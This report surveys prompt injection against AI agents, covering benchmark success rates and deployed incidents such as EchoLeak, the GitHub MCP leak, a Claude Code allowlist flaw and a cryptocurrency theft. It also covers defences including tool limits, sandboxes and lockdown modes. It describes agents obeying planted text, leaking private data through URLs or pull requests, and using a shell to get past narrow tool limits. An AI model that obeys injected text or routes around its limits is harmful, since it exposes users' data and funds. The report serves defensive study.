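The sandbox prevented all observed harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. Adding the mediator restored the uploads but let secrets out again. A search for lines copied from sensitive files stopped the leaks in the pilot, but in the larger set it missed a secret that the agent sent without the rest of the line.

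The samples are very small. The pilot has seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones, and the larger set has 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones. Each task was run twice, and both lost uploads in the pilot come from the same task. If all the runs were independent, zero harmful results in 14 attack runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and zero in 36 with a rate of up to about 8%. The uncertainty is greater than this because two runs of the same task are not fully independent. All the runs used one locally hosted model and fixed attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that this failure can occur, but a poor basis for estimating its frequency.

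An 80-run follow-up with two existing security tools, SafeAgents and OpenShell, showed the same conflict between preventing harm and completing ordinary tasks. Without the mediator, the agent caused no harm in nine valid attack runs but completed only two of four ordinary runs. With the mediator, it completed all four ordinary runs but leaked secrets in two of seven valid attack runs. Singh and Srinivasa could not score 12 of the 80 runs because the model that judged suspicious calls did not return a usable answer.

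They also tried checking the whole message. A rule that allowed only a few exact texts blocked both attacks, but it also rejected both legitimate reports because they represented a line break differently. A more flexible rule accepted both reports and still blocked both attacks. Checking the whole message works only when the developer knows in advance what a valid message contains, which is not the case for a free-form summary.

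## How far current models resist injection without these measures

Newer models ignore most of the injections in public benchmarks even without tool limits or document isolation. In Shavit's pilot from November 2026, GPT-5.2 followed the injected instruction in none of 20 runs. If models resisted attacks in general this well, these defences would prevent almost no attacks, and agents would complete fewer tasks.

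The pilot paired each of ten AgentDojo tasks with two attacker goals. Zero successes in 20 independent runs would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 14%, and runs that share a task are not fully independent. The false-data study provides a better estimate for the same undefended model, 0.2% across 935 ordinary injections.

Both tests used fixed attacks, so neither is good evidence of how well models resist new ones. Old attacks often fail on newer models. For example, gpt-5-mini followed only 2.83% of the LLMail-Inject texts that had beaten earlier assistants. According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is, so Google makes its test attacks as strong as it can and tries them on conversations the attacker hasn't seen. SecurityWeek reports results for two older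 models. An automated attack that learns from its failures succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario, and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind had hardened.

### One benchmark for several laboratories' models

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. It worked with several model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to turn the results into a benchmark. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models, covering 37 scenarios. In each scenario the attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making a payment.

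Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other laboratories' models | – | – | 24% to 53% |

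Gray Swan tested the Claude models without any safeguards specific to prompt injection. It tested the other models through their public services, which may have such safeguards, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Claude in this respect. Anthropic left out of the comparison any models that contestants had attacked directly, because those attacks are often tailored to their targets.

After 15 attempts, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools. The tool-calling scenarios are the closest to an email assistant.

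Fable 5.1's score combines results from two models. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content sent 23% of the runs, including about half of the coding runs, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 followed the injection in one of 1,653 runs, and Fable 5.1 in four of 5,471. Switching models made no visible difference, although five successful injections are too few for a close comparison.

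These scores also go out of date quickly. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic's results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate had risen to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Fable 5. The new attacks are the most likely reason for both increases.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 2026 update with results from OpenAI's own tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, a rate about 75 times lower. Only the figures for hidden instructions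 are relevant to assessing an agent that reads documents.

OpenAI's 3% and Anthropic's 0.1% are not comparable because the attacks and simulated tasks differ. A fair comparison would change only the model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method that isolates individual variables in this way, drawn from a study of 14 models.

### Browser agents before and after safeguards

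Anthropic tests its models for resistance to prompt injection in 129 simulated browser environments. In the results from May 2026, reported by VentureBeat, the attacker had ten attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 31.5% of the attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 50.7% against the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, and no attempt succeeded when Anthropic also turned off the model's extended reasoning.

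Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate without safeguards, but still followed 5.9% of injections, or about one in 17. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that it also had the lowest attack success rates in a separate Gray Swan comparison over 19 scenarios.

The safeguards include *probes*, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Probes work much like the classifiers that screen documents, so the 0.5% is for a model with a detector attached, and the 31.5% is a closer measure of the model's own resistance.

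Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against it in the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of all scenarios.

Rates from different publications can give a false impression of the trend. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and 8.0% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, about a quarter of the later rate for Opus 4.8. The newer model is unlikely to be four times as easy to hijack, and stronger attacks are a better explanation. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In the earlier test, Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

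### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The attacker fails once with probability 0.99, and fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
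|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 37% | 95% | over 99.9% |

An attacker can also target many people at once. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one of the thousand assistants would follow the instruction on average. That average holds whether or not the assistants fail independently. But if they all run on the same model, they will tend to fail together, so most such emails would hijack none of them and an occasional one would hijack many.

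Real attempts against a single target are not independent either. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If attempts were independent, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test set may have been small.

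Anthropic's coding test shows the same pattern in more detail. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. The last column below gives the expected number of scenarios with at least one successful attack, assuming every attempt had the same independent chance of success. All results are for models using extended reasoning.

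| Model | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached, of 40 | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.30% | 7 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

The attacker breached fewer scenarios than the simple formula predicts because its successes were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was most susceptible. In some others, 200 attempts all failed. Still, a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. With probes on, Opus 5 resisted more than 99.6% of attempts, but the attacker eventually succeeded in over a quarter of the scenarios.

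Surprisingly, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about 30 times as often here as attacks on Sonnet 5, even though Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. The latest release is therefore not necessarily the hardest to hijack. These models already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from November 9, and OpenAI's developer guide uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples. The successors may have lower rates, but that needs measuring for each model and setting.

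Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and each failed attempt increases the risk of detection. The 31 breached scenarios therefore don't predict how often attacks on deployed coding agents would succeed. But the attacker never trained against the newest models, and one that did might succeed more often.

### Whether a resistant model still needs restrictions

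The argument for relying on better models is strongest when attacks are rare and restrictions greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the earlier example, an assistant handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 contain an injection. At Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1%, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, adding a tool filter to an agent that already repeated the user's request reduced the number of completed tasks by about 10 per 100. If the reduction were the same for a newer model, the assistant would complete about 10,000 fewer tasks, and the filter would prevent at most 0.1 expected attacks. With an agent that followed 31.5% of injections, the filter could prevent up to about 31 attacks for the same reduction in completed tasks.

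That calculation works only for the most resistant models. Attacks on most of the rival models in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded at least 24% of the time within 15 attempts. The adaptive attacks by Ma and colleagues succeeded in 1.8% of cases against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, but in 52.4% against GPT-4o-mini. A developer who switches to a cheaper model could lose most of the protection without changing anything else in the product.

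The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. This is doubtful, because Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark more than doubled within two months. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A tool limit is less affected by this uncertainty because it works the same way regardless of the injection text.

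Resistance to injected instructions also does not carry over to false data, which misled the same GPT-5.2 agent in about half of the attacks that used it. A developer who relies on that resistance therefore still needs rules about values such as payment recipients.

Restrictions also differ in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. A feature that only summarises the inbox at login loses nothing when its developer permanently removes the payment tool, so a low injection success rate is no reason to keep it. The choice is harder for agents that need many tools and cannot plan their work in advance. If such an agent can only look things up and show the answer to its user, an injection success rate of 0.1% may be acceptable without further limits. If it can transfer a company's money, a thousand injected invoices at the same rate would produce one fraudulent payment on average. A cap on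 amounts or a list of approved payees would limit the loss whichever invoice got through.

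## Incidents and designs in deployed products

Researchers have found ways to hijack agents in several widely used products. Three of the cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents, a GitHub program that lets agents work with stored code, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In each case, an outsider's text could make the agent reveal private data:

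| Product | Untrusted source | Private data | Way out | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot ("EchoLeak", 2025) | An incoming email | Anything in Copilot's context | A web address in Copilot's output | A fix on Microsoft's servers |
| GitHub's MCP server (2025) | A public bug report | The user's private code and notes | A public proposal to change code | New limits and filters, some of them optional |
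| Claude Code (2026) | Any outside text the agent reads | Files and command output | A request to a pre-approved website | A software update |

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Security researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot leak company data without the victim clicking anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports.

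Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded two defences Copilot already had, a classifier that looked for injections and a safeguard that removed links. In the laboratory, Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could also evade a detector when they could adapt their text to it. The EchoLeak case doesn't show how many cruder attacks Copilot's classifier had stopped.

In the EchoLeak attack, the data left inside a web address, so the agent didn't need to send an email. Giving the agent fewer tools would have helped only if Microsoft had counted displaying web content as a tool. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that similar leaks had already appeared in a dozen products. This is why his dual-LLM proposal also restricted links and images.

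If a separate model without access to company files had read the email, the attack would have been stopped earlier, because that model would have had nothing to leak even if hijacked. The researchers made a similar point, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

The drawback of keeping untrusted documents and private data apart is that answering some questions requires both. To answer "does this supplier's quote fit our budget?", one model has to see the quote and the budget, or a separate reader model has to extract the price in a fixed format. Alternatively, one model could read both, with every outside address blocked in its answer. The employee would get the answer, but an injection could still falsify it.

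### The GitHub MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions as tools. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and change *repositories*, which hold a project's code. Anyone can post an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a prompt injection attack on repositories created for the purpose. The researchers asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the issues in a public repository. One issue contained an injection, and the agent copied details from private repositories, including the user's salary, into a public *pull request*, a proposed change to the code. The agent's software asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow tool calls.

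Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server, because the server had worked as intended. Only the content was malicious, not the tools, and most of the experiments use the same threat model.

A correct tool filter would have prevented this leak, because looking at issues doesn't require the tool that opens pull requests. The filter would not have helped if the user had asked the agent to fix the reported bugs, since the agent would then have needed that tool. A tool list also can't block access to private repositories while allowing access to public ones when the same file-reading tool opens both.

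Invariant Labs therefore recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session. This restricts the tools' arguments, much as Progent and ToolFence do, and would have stopped the leak whatever text the issue contained. The limit also prevents legitimate work across two repositories, such as copying a fix from one project to another. Invariant Labs has a commercial interest in this advice because it offers software that enforces such rules. It also reports that many ready-made injection detectors miss this attack, but gives no figures.

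### GitHub's later changes to the server

In August, GitHub's server began to block tool calls that would put a password or other credential into a public repository, although most users can override the block (GitHub, 2025). The block probably would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

In December, GitHub (2025) added a version of each of the three defences:

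- **Fewer tools:** users can select tools one at a time. Previously, somebody who wanted only two common tools had to load two groups containing 27.
- **Keeping untrusted content away:** an optional lockdown mode hides material in public repositories written by people without permission to change the code.
- **Cleaning:** fixed rules remove invisible characters, unsafe web markup and hidden text in code blocks. GitHub turned these on by default.

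Lockdown mode would have kept the planted issue away from the agent. But it also hides genuine bug reports written by strangers, so it doesn't suit an agent whose job is to sort them. The cleaning rules barely reduce the agent's usefulness because people rarely need invisible text, but they don't remove an injection written in ordinary visible words.

GitHub measured how much text the tool descriptions take up, but not how many attacks the changes prevent. Loading three to ten common tools instead of the default groups reduced the space that the descriptions use in the model's context by about 60% to 90%, which gives developers a reason to shorten the list even if nobody attacks them. In January, GitHub (2026) made part of the selection automatic, so that the server offers only tools that the user's access token permits. This filter doesn't remove any tools if the token permits all of them.

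A defence can also have flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a 2026 flaw in lockdown mode, which GitHub had added to make the server safer. When several people shared one server, the software ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. This was an ordinary programming mistake, and triggering it required no prompt injection.

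### An exception to Claude Code's tool limit

Claude Code lets users restrict which tools the agent may use. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-54316*, its page-fetching tool treated one site for sharing AI models as pre-approved, so the agent could open any page there without asking, even when the user's restrictions should have prevented it. Because outsiders can publish on the site, a prompt injection could make the agent send data to an attacker through its page requests. Anthropic distributed the fix through Claude Code's automatic updates.

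A tool limit would have stopped this attack if the software had applied it without the exception. Having a separate model read the fetched page would not have helped, because the data was sent out in the request, before any page came back. A filter that removes injected instructions would have had to recognise them when they first reached the agent.

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, described the same weakness in June. In Fogel's view, lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the agent needed (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

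Limiting an agent's tools protects less when one of them is general, such as a shell that runs arbitrary commands. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that agents will try almost any means to finish a task, so an agent whose narrow file tool fails may use the shell to do what the limit was meant to prevent.

### Chrome's limits on websites

Chrome's agent clicks and types on websites for the user, who may be logged in to many of them. The planning model reads the pages directly, so an injection can reach it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tries to limit the effects of such an injection.

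Chrome's design gives each task one set of sites the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. If the user wants the ingredients from a recipe page added to a supermarket basket, the recipe site belongs in the first set and the supermarket in the second. If an injection on the recipe page led the agent to try to open the user's email, the browser should block the attempt because the email site is in neither set. Chrome would also hide adverts and other embedded material from unrelated sites, so the model would not read any injections in them.

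A model decides which sites are relevant without seeing their pages. It can choose badly, but text on a page can't directly cause it to add a site. Ordinary software also stops the agent from opening web addresses it has made up, unless they are already known and public, because a new address could carry private data.

The first release tracked only the sites where the agent may act, and left the limit on reading for later. Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected users' tasks before tuning them.

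Another model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action the planner proposes. It receives a description of the action but no raw page content. Parker says that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. Unlike CaMeL's planner, however, Chrome's planner reads untrusted text, and the critic can only veto the actions it proposes.

Chrome's planner can therefore change its plan after reading a page, which CaMeL could not do in AgentDyn's tasks, but Chrome's protection is weaker than CaMeL's. An injection that promotes an overpriced product might lead to a purchase that appears to serve the user's request, and the critic has little information to detect this. Chrome also asks the user before it completes a purchase or sends a message, so a careful user may catch the mistake.

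Google tests the whole system with automated attacks and uses the attack success rate to judge each engineering change. Parker doesn't publish the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the site limits and the critic each contribute. Google also offers up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a serious breach.

### GitHub's read-only agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows run coding agents automatically, for example to improve documentation or write tests, often with nobody watching. GitHub assumes that an injection may take over the agent and separates its work from any change to the repository:

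1. Before the run, software turns the developer's description into stages with fixed permissions.
2. The agent runs in an isolated container, with read access to the repository and limited internet access. Other components hold the passwords and access keys.
3. The agent requests changes, such as a comment or a pull request, and the software stores the requests without carrying them out.
4. After the agent has stopped, ordinary software checks that the developer allowed each kind of change, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. It can also cap the number of changes, for instance at three pull requests per run.
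5. A separate job with write permission makes the changes that pass.

Here the agent reads the untrusted text, and ordinary software carries out the actions. That software can't follow an instruction injected into a comment because it only checks and posts the text. GitHub's documentation states that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository. This protection comes from the permissions and doesn't depend on which model runs the agent, though it does require the container and the checks to work correctly.

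An injection can still influence the changes indirectly. It might make the agent write a false comment or propose faulty code, and either could pass the checks. A person may not review the result, because some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. A private fact that doesn't resemble a credential might also get through the search for secrets, as a secret got past a similar search in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment.

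GitHub acknowledges a trade-off in keeping secrets from the agent. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and much of the machine's file system, and any of those files might contain a password. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to most of the file system and hides selected parts. The published description doesn't include an attack success rate or the number of tasks that fail because of the restrictions.

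### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode lets users switch off many of the ways ChatGPT can send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February and for personal accounts in June.

Browsing in this mode uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also restricts or disables:

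- images in responses,
- Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources,
- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks,
- live connections to other services,
- file downloads.

Removing images and live requests closes the kind of route EchoLeak used. Injections can still reach the model, because a stored page can contain planted text too. The model may still give a false answer, but it has fewer ways to send the conversation to the attacker.

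Lockdown Mode disables much of what makes ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI says most users don't need it and recommends it for people who face more serious threats, such as executives and security teams. An organisation's administrators can still allow specific apps and specific actions within them. Each exception makes the assistant more useful but may open a new route for data to leak, as the mediator did in Singh and Srinivasa's tests.

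OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning software enforces them whatever the model does. This supports the claim that the disabled routes are closed. OpenAI also says the mode reduces the ways an injection could leak data, but does not report how many attacks it prevents or how much work is lost.

### How Claude Code reads web pages

When Claude Code opens a web page, a separate model call usually reads it. The main model receives that call's answer instead of the raw page, according to Anthropic's security documentation. Of these four products, Claude Code comes closest to having one model read and another act.

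The separation is incomplete because the answer is free text, which can carry injected content to the main model, as Cheng and Tsao found with email summaries. Claude Code also skips this step for some fetches.

Other limits control what the agent can do after reading. In Manual mode, the agent starts with read-only permissions and asks before editing files or running most commands. In Auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a classifier reviews the agent's actions. This avoids tiring the user with questions, but it replaces the user's approval with a model's judgement.

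Limiting one of an agent's tools does not necessarily prevent the agent from causing the same effect with another. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder, but a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. Anthropic therefore offers a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network connections available to shell commands. The documentation gives no success rates for attacks with and without these measures.

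Claude's programming interface has a different restriction. Its page-fetching tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so the model can't leak data by constructing a new one. Willison points out in *Claude API* that an attacker may still be able to supply an address, because addresses in the user's messages count as approved and many applications put outside text into those messages.

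### Industry guidance

On June 3, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. It recommends limiting an agent to the actions and data it strictly needs, and warns against relying on detection alone. Controls should sit outside the model, where injected text can't override them, and classifiers can then reduce the attacks that remain. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended much the same approach six months earlier.

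The Forum applies the "lethal trifecta" test to an email assistant and reaches much the same options as Meta did. Each option prevents the assistant from doing some useful work. For example, an assistant that ignores unknown senders can't handle a new customer's enquiry, and one that can email only a fixed list of recipients can't reply to it.

Software that grants each permission when the agent needs it and revokes it immediately afterwards might reduce this loss. The Forum presents this as an open research question and notes that for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, the user would have to keep granting the same access. It also shares Willison's concern about users who click through approval requests.

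The Forum's advice is consistent with the experiments, but it isn't separate evidence that the defences work, because the Forum reports no new tests. The advice draws on discussions with security experts and on published designs, including CaMeL. The Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks.

Fogel gives similar advice but puts more weight on what happens after an injection succeeds. He wants software that can detect and stop a hijacked agent automatically, because an attack may unfold within minutes. He considers the trifecta and Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" helpful for limiting damage, but not complete defences. Researchers, he says, have already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present.

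### Injection in the wild

In a May 2026 theft, an encoded message on the social network X caused two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The OECD summary is AI-generated, so its details may be unreliable.

The attacker only needed to make the agents use a payment tool, not steal private data. The trifecta test would not have identified this danger because it is about data theft. A tool filter would have blocked the transfer if the agents' task had been only to read or answer posts. If users were meant to order payments through posts, the agents needed the transfer tool, and the better defence would have been a rule about who could order a payment, to whom and for how much. A cleaner would have had to recognise an instruction that was not in plain language.

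More such attacks may follow. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how many attacks they have tried or how many worked.

The available figures measure different things. Willison's dozen products had a similar weakness, whether or not anyone exploited it. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak concerns known exploitation of one flaw, and it depends on the company's ability to detect an attack designed to go unnoticed by the victim. The cryptocurrency theft is a single loss. None of these figures measures what share of documents contain injections or how often injections succeed, so they can't replace the attack success rates from experiments.

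Disclosure is also selective. Researchers gain attention, and sometimes a reward, for breaking a well-known product, but have little reason to write up failed attacks. A company may announce a new defence in detail but never reveal a small breach that it fixed. Published cases therefore overrepresent striking failures in popular products, while companies' own pages mostly describe what their defences are meant to do.

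Prevented attacks are even harder to count. If a tool filter withholds the sending tool, an agent that would have obeyed an injection may just finish its summary, and nothing in the log looks like an attack. Refused calls are easier to record, but many are legitimate, as in Shavit's audit. A company that counted every refusal as a prevented attack would therefore greatly exaggerate its success.

Comparing the losses of people who do and don't use Lockdown Mode would not easily show how much it protects them, because people who turn it on probably face more attacks than others and are also more careful. A company could learn more by replaying the same attacks and ordinary tasks with each restriction on and off. Google already measures attack success this way when it changes Chrome's defences. Publishing those rates alongside the number of tasks completed would let outsiders judge the result.
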